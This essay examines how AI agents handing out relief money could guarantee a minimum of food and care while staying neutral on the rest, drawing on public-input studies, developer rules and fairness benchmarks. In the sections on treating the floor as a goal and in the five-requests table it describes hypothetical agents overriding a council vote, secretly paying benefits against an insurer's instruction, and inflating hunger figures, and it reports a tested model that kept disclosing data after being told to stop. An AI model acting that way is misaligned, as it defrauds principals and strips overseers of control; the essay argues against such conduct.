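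In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect this. They ask a varied set of people, or language models playing them, whether a rule permits or prohibits each of a series of cases. If *p* is the average judgment on a case, counting "permits" as 1 and "prohibits" as 0, the case's ambiguity score is 4*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose ten residents judge whether the equality principle permits larger payments to tenants. If they split evenly, the score is 1, the maximum. If nine say yes and one says no, it is 0.36, and if they all agree, it is 0. The rule's overall score is the average over the cases.

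In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They had expected the opposite, since people can read what they like into vague rules. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. If the same held for a social minimum, drafters would lose little support by writing "ten days of food and clean water" instead of "a decent standard of living".

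There is some reason for doubt, because the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters. In the European surveys, by contrast, unconditional help was popular mainly as a general principle. Even so, a concrete rule is safer for an AI system. Dong and colleagues cite a finding by Clifford and colleagues that different interpreters applying the same constitution agreed only 73 percent of the time. Two companies could adopt the public's 75 principles word for word and still train models that divide the flood money differently.

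### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, began with answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and about a third of them living in the United States, reviewed prompts on which people might disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, a participant ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

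The 80 percent figure measures participants' agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. It does not show that 80 percent of people agree with the Model Spec itself, which the participants never reviewed. The model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have ranked many of the answers much as people did even without rules to follow. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings, and that a different model could have interpreted the same text differently.

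Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about what a model may say, including political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI says it is cautious about changing the political rules partly because permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, which suggests that at least some participants wanted a model to do more for users than the rules allowed. A participant judging a single answer has little reason to consider this danger. Helping one resident write a persuasive letter about the remaining 4 million dollars seems harmless, but an agent that wrote a different letter for each of 100,000 voters could decide the outcome.

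Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company did not ask participants whether the drafts matched what they had meant. It also says that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that had more authority in the document. That is sensible for rules about weapons, but it gives the public the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, and a guaranteed minimum would have to be one of those rules.

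### A prompt about basic income

Participants in the same study also said what a good answer should do or avoid. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria in a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, released in January 2026. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 to 10, with negative ratings for things the model should avoid. They could also write and rate their own.

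At least one prompt concerned redistribution, specifically whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants wanted arguments on both sides, evidence from real trials and a serious discussion of whether the payments would discourage work. On average, they gave negative ratings to clear, one-sided positions and to hints that poorer people are lazy. One criterion was that the response should consider a payment that would keep people from starving but not cover all their bills, so they would still have a reason to find a job.

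That last criterion is close to the argument many of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students made for a floor that was not too high. The other answers fit an agent that explains disputed policies without choosing among them. The evidence is thin because typically fewer than 20 people rated the criteria for a prompt. They were also judging a conversation about a policy, and someone who wants a balanced essay on basic income may still want an agent to feed people first when it has food to hand out.

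How researchers combine the ratings also matters, because one enthusiast can have as much influence as 16 people who mildly agree. In the full dataset, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average scores 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10, and that nobody else saw, also scores 10 × 1 = 10.

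A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, chosen by their average ratings. This version includes the idea of a subsistence-level basic income in a criterion about incentives to work. But averages protect dissenters less than group-aware consensus does. If 90 percent of raters give a criterion 8 and the other 10 percent give it −8, the average is 6.4, which is high enough to look like agreement. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

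They tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Scores matched the whole crowd's ordering of a pair of answers about 75 percent of the time. Written criteria thus predict a crowd's average preference much better than any one member's, but a floor has to be acceptable to nearly all members.

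### Asking about jobs and agents

Other exercises have come closer to the topic of economic security. For *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill used a newer version of Polis with more than 1,000 Americans, who cast 87,317 votes. The software again found two groups. The larger, with 773 people, had more Democrats and independents and wanted more regulation of AI. The other 273 people were more often Republican, more hopeful about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach.

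The resulting consensus text on employment includes the view that a company that replaces people with AI should at least help them retrain or give them fair severance pay. This is a minimum of a sort, and "at least" leaves open what else the workers might deserve. But it is much narrower than a social minimum, because the company pays rather than the taxpayer, and only people who lost a job through no fault of their own qualify, the kind of recipient survey respondents are most willing to help. The text also covers only what companies should do and gives no instructions to a model.

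Stanford FSI, an institute for international studies at Stanford University, describes a forum where participants discussed how AI agents should behave. They favored using agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medicine and finance. They were more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as privacy protections or user control. Distributing a flood fund is a high-stakes financial task, so people like these might accept an agent in that role only if a family could appeal a refusal to a human official.

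Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior and letting them discuss them before they vote. For a guaranteed minimum, a developer could describe the flooded city and ask people to judge specific actions, such as feeding the prisoners in the county jail, making newcomers wait for a housing allowance, or building the mayor's hidden switch. Separate questions could cover the money left over after everyone has food and shelter, with "leave it to the city" among the answers. The seed examples should include a minimum and some objections to it. Then, if the minimum is missing from the final principles, the developer will know that people voted it down.

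## Writing the rules and staying neutral above the floor

Suppose the public votes for the principle that nobody should go without food. The developer still has to tell the model what to do about it. The principle could be a constraint, so the model never helps push anyone below the floor. It could be a default, so the model meets the floor first when no instruction settles the matter. Or it could be a goal, so the model works to achieve the floor regardless of its instructions.

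Let *D*(*y*) be how far people fall short of the floor if the agent takes action *y*, and *D*(0) how far they fall short if it refuses the task. A constraint rules out any action for which *D*(*y*) is greater than *D*(0). The constraint has to apply to each person separately, or the agent could starve one family to feed two. Under a default, the agent picks the action with the lowest *D* among those its instructions allow. Under a goal, it picks the action with the lowest *D* among all those it is able to take, including forbidden ones.

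Imagine that 300 of the flooded households have no food. An agent with only a constraint could refuse to run the fund. That would push nobody lower, but all 300 would stay hungry. An agent with a default feeds them first if the city has given it no rule. If the council has voted to spend the whole fund on a levee, the agent with a default pays for the levee, while an agent with a goal buys food anyway.

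### Why the floor should not be a goal

A goal is attractive because a family is equally hungry whether the agent took its food or failed to send any. Most of us would also admire a human official who broke the rules to feed that family.

The problem is the power the agent would need. Suppose the council voted five to four for the levee because it expected the churches to feed people, and the agent calculates that they can't. The agent may well be right about the food. But nobody in the city could stop it from moving the money, or from doing so again next month for a worse reason. The residents would be under its power even if it meant well. The floor limits domination as well as guaranteeing a minimum, so an agent that overrode lawful decisions to secure the minimum would violate the floor.

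The comparison with the official is also misleading. A city can dismiss or prosecute an official who breaks the rules, but a developer may run the same model in thousands of cities. If the model is wrong about when to break the rules, it would do damage in all of them at once.

A goal is also hard to contain. If a month's food costs 400 dollars for a flooded household at home and 40 dollars for a household in a famine abroad, an agent trying to get as many people as possible above the floor would send the city's fund abroad, where it could feed ten times as many families. People who think nobody should starve have not necessarily agreed to let software overrule an elected council to prevent it. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment wrote several principles against rule by AI and none that would authorize this.

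OpenAI and Anthropic have reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI reasons that it would otherwise be judging moral questions for everyone. Claude's constitution has a short list of hard constraints, things the model must never do. Anthropic explains that these restrict Claude's own actions and are not outcomes for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constraint does not require it to do whatever would prevent one.

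If the council is wrong about the churches, this restraint will leave some families hungry. An agent with the goal of feeding everyone would have fed them. The agent can still tell the council, before any money is transferred, that 300 households have no food and that the churches can supply only 120 of them, and ask it to vote again. The council could also give the agent that goal. If it tells the agent to get food to every household by Friday, the agent should pursue that energetically, because the council can change or withdraw the order.

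### Five requests

| Request | Constraint | Default | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether top taxes should rise | Does not apply | Does not apply | Argues for whatever would pay for the minimum |
| Write an op-ed against the welfare state | Does not apply | Does not apply | Refuses, or writes it badly |
| Divide an emergency fund, with no rule given | Takes nothing essential from anyone, but may leave people hungry | Meets essential needs first | Meets essential needs first, even if the city then objects |
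| Cut an insurer's benefits lawfully | Declines cuts that leave someone without essential care | Makes the cuts, because the instruction settles the matter | Keeps paying, secretly if necessary |
| Hold workers by debt | Refuses | Offers no protection, because the employer's instruction settles the matter | Refuses, and tries to free the workers |

An answer about taxes moves no money, so only the commitment to neutrality applies. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec uses almost exactly this question as an example (OpenAI, 2025). The approved answer covers revenue for public services and rich people's greater ability to pay, then the risks of lower investment and of wealth moving abroad, without taking a side.

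The op-ed is a harder case, because a persuasive article could contribute to a law that leaves someone without food. The constraint should still allow the agent to help write it, because readers and legislators would make the decision, and a rule against helping them hear one side would end neutrality. Hayek could have written an op-ed against most of the welfare state while defending a minimum, and Nozick could have written one against the minimum too. The agent should help with either, and be just as willing to help with a reply. OpenAI allows its models to write political persuasion for a general audience, but not messages designed to manipulate a particular person or group. That rule permits an op-ed for the local paper but not a version written to play on the money worries of 18-to-25-year-olds.

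A constraint is insufficient for managing the emergency fund because it only rules out certain uses of the 6 million dollars. The agent also needs the default, which is to buy food before anything else.

The three readings differ most on the insurer's request. Suppose the insurer tells its agent to reduce benefits wherever the policies and the law allow. Of 5,000 policyholders, 4,940 would lose something they can manage without, such as a gym allowance. The other 60 would lose oxygen or dialysis and have no other way to pay for it. An agent with a constraint makes the 4,940 cuts, returns the other 60 files to a manager, and explains why. An agent with a goal secretly continues the 60 payments, which defrauds the insurer.

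A libertarian can object that the insurer owes only what its contracts promise, and that any duty to rescue the 60 belongs to charities or the state. But the agent's refusal does not stop the insurer, because the manager can still sign the 60 cuts herself, and then the patients know who made the decision. This reply gets weaker as more insurers use the same model. If nearly all of them did and no staff remained to sign anything, the refusal would in effect give the developer a veto over lawful contracts. The list of things a model refuses to do should therefore be short, and developers should publish it before anyone depends on the model.

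The constraint is not perfectly neutral between moral theories either. Cutting off dialysis takes away something a patient already receives, while the levee vote withholds food that nobody had begun to receive. The constraint treats these differently, although the people affected may be equally badly off. Many people accept that distinction, though utilitarians mostly reject it.

Anyone who accepts the floor should agree that an agent should refuse to help an employer plan to hold workers by debt, even where the law permits such contracts or the police ignore them. The readings differ on what the agent should do next. An agent that treats the floor as a goal might write to the police or to the workers. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, including by whistleblowing, although the company may report a case to the police, after human review, if someone faces an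 imminent threat of serious physical harm. The ban on enforcement leaves the brickmaker largely unprotected if his employer draws up the plan without the model, but it also spares the many employers whom a model would wrongly report.

The table suggests that a developer needs both a constraint, so that no employer can switch off the protection with an instruction, and a default, so that the agent has a reason to feed people.

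### What the developers' documents contain

On political topics, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, whose work calls for "professional reticence". By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but it should state well-established facts plainly. OpenAI asks its models to give context on moral questions without taking a stance, but to say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

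Neither company has made clear how a model should answer someone who asks whether a city may let a family go hungry. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to adequate food, so the model could take a side, as it would on slavery. It could just as well stay neutral, as it would on taxes, because Nozick would have objected to taxing anyone to provide that food.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on fairness do not settle how to divide the flood fund. For OpenAI, fairness mainly means ignoring irrelevant details and treating similar cases alike. Its example is a proof that should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Equal shares, shares by loss and shares by need can all meet that standard, because each can treat similar households alike. Anthropic lists fairness, justice and equality, and the safety of vulnerable groups, among many values for Claude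 to weigh, and deliberately does not rank them.

The companies differ more on power. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It argues that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems could remove this check by doing the work instead. OpenAI lists specific harms that its models should never facilitate, including forced labor, persecution and mass surveillance. It also prohibits using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". The mayor's hidden switch would fail Anthropic's questions about secrecy and accountability. It is less clear which of OpenAI's prohibitions would apply, unless cutting families off counts as "targeted or scaled exclusion".

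Neither document sets a minimum standard of living, though Anthropic hopes that AI will help lift billions of people out of poverty. Its newer constitution is weaker here than its 2023 principles, which mentioned an adequate standard of living. The closest provisions concern emergencies. Claude should point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has restricted it to other topics. OpenAI tells its models to try to prevent imminent harm, for example by warning a user about unstable scaffolding, but considers it overstepping for a model to call the police for a frightened user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe later updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers and smaller clarifications, and mention no change to the rules on politics or fairness.

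A developer who wanted a floor would therefore have to write one. It might read as follows.

> Do not deprive anyone of the food, water, shelter or urgent medical care they need, or help others do so. Do not help anyone gain power over people who cannot check or escape it. When you distribute goods and nobody with authority has given you a rule, meet those urgent needs first. If a lawful decision leaves those needs unmet, do not override it, but report the shortfall to someone who can change it. Do not take sides on how the rest should be shared.

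OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority, and these sentences could be assigned levels in the same way. Nobody can override a root rule, and most root rules are prohibitions, so the first two sentences would fit at that level. The sentence about urgent needs could be a developer-level default. The city that deploys the agent could then replace it with its own rule, but a resident chatting with the agent could not persuade it to stop feeding the neighbors. Under this scheme, the model should do nothing when two root rules conflict, which is dangerous for a floor. If the floor conflicted with the privacy rule because the agent needed to give a driver a diabetic's address, doing nothing could leave the diabetic without insulin.

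OpenAI's rule on objectivity has only user-level authority, so both users and the businesses that deploy a model can change it. A user who asks for a one-sided op-ed changes it knowingly. But a business can also have the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not realize the business has done so. A mayor could likewise have the agent recommend his favorite formula to 2,000 households. An agent doing public work should stay neutral even if the mayor instructs it otherwise, or at least tell residents who chose its opinions.

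The developer must also decide whether to explain the rule. *Claude's new constitution*, from Anthropic, argues that explaining the company's reasons thoroughly makes training more likely to cultivate good values. But choosing which reasons to give is awkward when the rule rests on an overlapping consensus, because its members accept the rule for different reasons. Saying that nobody should starve because suffering is bad adopts the utilitarian's reason, while appealing to human dignity comes closer to Aquinas. It is probably best to list several reasons without endorsing any of them. This would give the model some guidance in new cases, though less than a single theory would.

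### A floor that does not rest on preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a very different floor. They think developers should stop aligning AI with people's preferences because these often sustain corruption, prejudice and misinformation. Their floor has four parts. Competence is the objective, meaning that the system solves the user's problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how it may do so. The system may not trade any honesty for better results, and it refuses if no honest and lawful answer exists.

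Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan welcome two kinds of pluralism. A system should adapt to local language, manners and conventions, and it should present the range of reasonable views on genuine conflicts of value, such as growth against conservation. They reject a third kind, in which a system adopts a local value that violates the floor, and their main example is corruption. In a survey of the Middle East and North Africa, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty was never justifiable. A model that matched local opinion there might help people arrange bribes.

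They anticipate the objection that the floor's values, such as accuracy and honesty, are Western values presented as universal. They concede that any defense of the floor belongs to some tradition, but argue that each part has a benchmark other than opinion. Claims can be checked against reality, and the competence of advice against its outcomes. Honesty depends on whether a system's statements match its own internal estimates, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Attitudes to gender roles have no such benchmark, so a developer who wanted to follow them could only count how many people hold each view.

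The argument works well for accuracy and less well for lawfulness. Virginia, for example, enforced its slave laws quite predictably in 1850. Kazeev and Phan say that their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but the four parts alone do not seem to do that. They report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate model would explain the harm, yet nothing in accuracy, honesty or lawfulness forbids helping a parent who has heard the evidence and still wants to hit their child. Kazeev and Phan leave room for separate safety rules against lawful but harmful requests, and an AI would have to rely mostly on those rules to refuse. A limit on domination would explain what is wrong in such cases much better than lawfulness does.

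Their floor also contains no social minimum. By their test, a question is a legitimate conflict of value if no outside benchmark settles it and either answer is compatible with the floor. Whether to tax people to feed others seems to qualify, so their agent could honestly, accurately and lawfully cut off the 60 patients. Their distrust of basing rules on what people accept is partly healthy, since popular support for a strong leader is no reason to help one. But the minimum in the flooded city has to rest on what people accept, because medical evidence of how much water a family needs can't show that the neighbors must pay for it.

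Kazeev and Phan are most useful on honesty. They point out that a system judged only by outcomes will discover beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how likely a treatment is to work so that the patient keeps taking it. An agent whose goal was to secure the minimum would be tempted to lie too. If 300 households had no food and the council was hesitating, the agent could report 600. This is another reason not to make the floor a goal, and a reason to make honesty a constraint on how the agent argues for it.

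### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can't be fully neutral because people with political views choose the training data, write the instructions and judge the answers. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight techniques for approximating it in single answers, in whole systems and across the market. These include refusing, presenting a range of reasonable views, disclosing a slant, and letting people choose among models with different slants. Several of these techniques help much less when an agent is handing out money. A family whose home has flooded did not choose the city's agent and can't switch to another, and if the agent refuses, nobody gets paid.

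An agent is neutral in aim if it does not try to help any side, and neutral in effect if no side gains from what it does. Suppose half of the 2,000 households are tenants and half owners, and the agent publishes what each formula would pay them from the remaining $4 million.

| | Equal shares | By losses | By need | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenant household | $2,000 | $800 | $3,500 | $800 |
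| Each owner household | $2,000 | $3,200 | $500 | $500 |
| Total for 2,000 households | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $1.3 million |

Some tenants who had favored compensation for losses change their minds when they learn that it would leave them 2,700 dollars worse off than a rule based on need. The agent is neutral in aim but not in effect. Withholding the figures would also have affected the vote, in the other direction. Rawls thought political institutions could not achieve neutrality of effect and should not try, and the same seems true of an agent that tells people the truth.

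Good intentions are still too weak a standard, because a system can be partial without meaning to be. *Justice After Identity* warns that a model that reliably uses the language of rights, inclusion and compromise may only be repeating the professional norms of the people who trained it. Calling that output unbiased would make one historical morality the baseline for judging all the others. For example, if the agent proposed the average of the three formulas, the proposal would sound moderate, but it would be a fourth formula that no resident had asked for.

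Another objection is that silence favors existing arrangements. OpenAI accepts this about conversation and tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly that courts had often treated the existing distribution of property as neutral and any departure from it as taking sides, although laws had produced that distribution too. In the flooded city, leaving the 4 million dollars in the bank favors an owner with savings, who can wait for a decision, over a tenant who is borrowing at high interest to replace his tools.

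This objection is right that delay favors some residents over others, but it doesn't show that the agent should choose a formula. Paying by need also takes a side, and residents can at least vote out the council that left the money in the bank. The agent should instead make the effects of delay clear to the council. It can report what each group loses each week and ask for a decision by a certain date. The objection is most serious where the people who gain from delay also control the council, as Robeyns fears the rich may come to do. Neutrality then leaves their advantage in place, and the limit on domination applies only if their control has become unchecked.

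*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes how a model can look neutral overall while failing everyone it talks to. Suppose 1,000 tenants tell the agent that need is the fairest formula, 1,000 owners tell it that losses are, and it agrees with all of them. Its answers are balanced overall, but it has given no resident an argument against their own view.

To prevent this, the paper proposes that the model present a contested view as one of several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only for a reason. The agent should revise its plan if an engineer tells it that a well it had listed as clean is contaminated, but not if the mayor just repeats for the third time that his formula is fair. In a small test, two commercial models often moved toward the user's opinion without giving a good reason.

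Presenting disagreement suits questions above the floor, where the agent has no position of its own to defend, but it needs more care at the floor itself. If a user asks, the agent should say that libertarians reject a tax-funded minimum. It should not repeat this every time it delivers food, because a hungry family has not asked to discuss whether it deserves help.

### When the agent cannot abstain

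An agent that has to pay out the 4 million dollars can't avoid taking a side, as it could if it were only discussing the money. Any schedule of payments determines who gets what, as does paying nothing, and even the order of the deliveries favors someone.

The best reply is to ask. OpenAI requires agents to work within a scope agreed with the user, including how much they may spend and when they must stop for approval. They must seek permission before going beyond that scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. In public work, it matters whom the agent asks. If it lets the mayor answer a question that belongs to the council, it helps him take a power that isn't his. Asking too often also fails, because people who have to approve every trivial step will soon approve everything.

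If nobody answers, the agent can follow a stated or legal rule, such as a disaster statute that pays for uninsured losses. Sunstein's objection applies here, since the statute reflects whoever had influence when the legislature passed it. But residents can read the law, challenge its application in court and elect people to change it, none of which they can do with a preference inside a model.

Where there is no rule either, the agent has to use a default and should disclose it. It could tell the city that it used equal shares because nobody gave it a formula, show what the payments would have been under the other formulas, and say how long the city has to change the decision. Kazeev and Phan similarly recommend that when a law forces a system to leave information out, the system should omit as little as it legally can and, where the law allows, say that it has done so. Disclosure lets the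 people who lose by equal shares object in time, though it does not make equal shares neutral.

The agent can also postpone much of the choice. Each household could immediately receive the lowest amount that any formula still under discussion would give it, which is 800 dollars for a tenant and 500 for an owner. These payments would total 1.3 million dollars, and nobody would have to pay anything back, whichever formula the council adopts. The other 2.7 million would stay unspent until the council votes.

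That calculation depends on which formulas the agent includes. Suppose one resident wants the whole 4 million spent on a levee. Her proposal would give households nothing, so including it reduces the safe advance to zero. If the agent excludes her proposal, it has decided that her view isn't serious. The agent should therefore ask the council for the list of options before paying anything above the minimum. The council can approve that list long before it agrees on a formula.

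## Testing whether a model keeps to both parts

A developer who has trained a model on such a rule needs one score for how often it leaves someone below the minimum when the money would have covered everyone, and another for how far it favors more or less equality once everyone has enough. An agent that gives each of the 2,000 flooded households exactly 3,000 dollars would score perfectly on equality but leave the family that needs 9,000 for dialysis below the minimum. Another agent might bring every family up to the minimum but then always spend the rest on the poorest tenants, and so choose a theory of justice for the city.

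### Breaches and leanings

The breach rate is the share of tasks in which the model leaves somebody below the minimum even though the budget could cover everyone. A refusal to act should count as a breach if it leaves anyone short. The developer should separately count plans that put people under unchecked power, since an agent could provide food for every family but do it with a payment system that the mayor can secretly switch off.

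To measure the lean, the tester uses tasks in which everyone already has enough. The model can pick a more equal split, pick a less equal one, or return the question to the city. If it picks the more equal split *E* times and the less equal one *U* times in *N* tasks, its lean is

*L* = (*E* − *U*) / *N*

which runs from −1 to 1.

In an invented example, a model does 200 tasks of each kind. It leaves someone below the minimum in 4 of the first 200, a breach rate of 2 percent. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept a rate of up to 5 percent, the model passes this test, but only just, because 4 breaches in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 5 percent. In the other 200 tasks, which test how it divides the remaining money, it picks the more equal split 180 times, or 90 percent, and the less equal one 20 times, which gives a lean of 0.8 toward equality. The margin of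 error on the 90 percent is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the preference.

Even a 2 percent failure rate would leave 40 of the city's 2,000 households without something essential if the agent decided about each household separately. The developer should also read the four failed cases, because four arithmetic mistakes would be easier to fix than four plans that all left out the prisoners in the county jail.

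### Why 50 percent is not neutral

Suppose a different model picks the more equal split exactly half the time, which gives it a lean of zero. It may be choosing at random, in which case two families in the same position can get different amounts for no reason. Or it may pick the more equal split in all 100 tasks where the user claims to be a socialist and the less equal one in all 100 where the user claims to be a conservative.

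The figure also depends on the options in the tasks. If the less equal option always gives one household nine-tenths of the money, a model that picks it half the time is unusually tolerant of inequality, but the same rate means very little if the options give that household 51 percent and 50 percent. We mostly want a neutral agent to ask the city. A model that returned 190 of the 200 questions to the city, and chose the more equal split in 9 of the other 10, would have a lean of only 0.04. The developer should therefore report how often the model asks alongside the lean, and check whether its behavior stays the same when irrelevant details change.

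*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) offers a way to detect coin-tossing. If a model takes some action in a share *p* of identical runs, its decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over versions of the case with different stakes. This is 1 minus the ambiguity score of Dong and colleagues. A model that takes the action half the time scores 0, and one that always or never takes it scores 1. Consistently waiting for a human counts as decisive, so an agent that always asks the city would score high.

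The researchers tested nine models as agents in three invented jobs. In the first, a chemical plant was leaking and the agent had orders to wait for legal review. In the second, the agent could sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company wanted a direct answer about its data policy. Both choices were defensible in each case. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of every case at each of five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times.

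Rewording alone changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by as much as 99 percentage points, from almost never on one paraphrase to nearly always on another. For eight of the nine models, the rate changed by more than 50 points in at least one case. On the data policy, six of the nine had a decisiveness below 0.20. Good behavior on one job also did not carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

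Three cases is a small sample, and none involved dividing money. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing alignment can apply to, which is rather strong given that several models handled the chemical leak almost perfectly. But their results are a strong reason not to trust a breach rate measured with only one wording.

Their method applies well to the flood fund, where some changes to a task should leave the payments unchanged and others should change them in a known way.

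| What the tester changes | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The wording of the request | Make the same payments |
| The currency | Make the same payments after conversion |
| The country | Secure the same food, water and care at local prices |
| The user's stated politics | Make the same payments and ask just as often |
| How hungry the families are | Never become less likely to feed them as hunger gets worse |
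| Whether the council has voted for a formula | Follow the vote above the minimum |

The last row tests whether an agent is too sure of itself. In the data policy case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so committed to openness that it kept giving customers the details after the legal team had told it that the internal documents contained errors, and after a customer had asked to read the policy online. An agent that favors paying by need just as firmly might keep doing so after the council has voted for equal shares.

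Detecting small differences between versions takes many tasks. If a model picks the more equal split in 90 percent of 200 tasks for left-wing users and 84 percent of 200 tasks for right-wing users, the 6-point gap could still be due to chance.

### How models divide goods

Researchers have measured how equally language models share things much more often than whether the models respect a minimum. Their studies are therefore mostly evidence about the lean, which varies a great deal with the task.

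In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each hand out 50 tasks per run to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. A recipient counted as better off the more tasks it got. Giving the tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them around was more equal. They scored equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If six recipients shared all the tasks evenly and the other six got none, the score would be 0.5.

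The models scored between 0.415 (GPT-5) and 0.637 (Kimi K2). Assigning the work at random scored 0.817, so every model's allocation was less equal than a random one. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favor total output by default.

The ranking multiplies each model's equality score by its efficiency. A rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks ranked above all 20 models, but so did a rule based only on efficiency. Random assignment ranked above 15 of them. A city that chose its agent by this combined score would therefore not know whether the agent favored equality or disregarded it.

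The lean was also easy to shift. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they used instructions that included a threat of penalties for high inequality, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.49 to 0.72. A mayor who wrote the agent's instructions could probably shift the lean too, without mentioning any formula. The experiment had no minimum, but adding one would be simple. A minimum of two tasks per recipient would use 24 of the 50, and the tester could count how often a model left someone with fewer.

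Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide a few goods and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment. One problem involved dividing three items and 5 units of money among three recipients who valued the items differently.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
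| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets item 1, B gets item 2 and C gets item 3, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to B makes all three equal. People proposed this in 55 percent of their answers, GPT-4o in 8 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of finished divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. The other two models almost never picked it. The menu made a difference partly because the models tested were poor at searching for a solution and handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them most. Current models are far better at such searches, but a test of the floor should still make the model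 build the whole plan, because recognizing a good plan on a list is easier.

In a newer comparison, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, had already answered. Each participant was one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. In one question, the participant received items they valued at 73 dollars, out of a total of 236, and was asked whether the share was acceptable. A quarter of the total is 59 dollars, so the share was more than proportional, though another pirate might still have had something better.

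The models gave the same answer as the individual person 55 to 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched 61 percent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. People accepted about half of the shares that met only the looser standards of fairness, while the most advanced models accepted almost none. An agent bargaining for a tenant could therefore turn down an offer that the tenant would have accepted. Han and colleagues point out that a stricter rule is not safer when no exactly fair division exists.

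The form of the question mattered too. When asked whether a share was acceptable, models usually checked whether they had a quarter of the value or whether anyone else had more. When offered a swap, they reasoned mainly about their own gain. Most models never gave up value to help another pirate, though a substantial proportion of people did. Replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees, or the treasure with disaster relief, made little systematic difference. That consistency is more encouraging than the 99-point swings among agents. But the study's fairness standards don't account for need, so its results don't show whether a model would give the insulin to the diabetic.

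In games played for money, the results depend on the model and on how long the game lasts. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that Google's Gemma loses 0.542 units of satisfaction for each dollar it has above the other player's amount. Giving the other player a dollar narrows the gap by two dollars, so Gemma gains about 1.08 units from the smaller gap and loses 1 from having less money. On these figures, it would keep giving until both had the same amount. Gemma also accepted any positive offer, however unfair, whereas people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

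*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models and finds that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size or generation does. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, more than OpenAI's newest models did. The human average is 40 percent.

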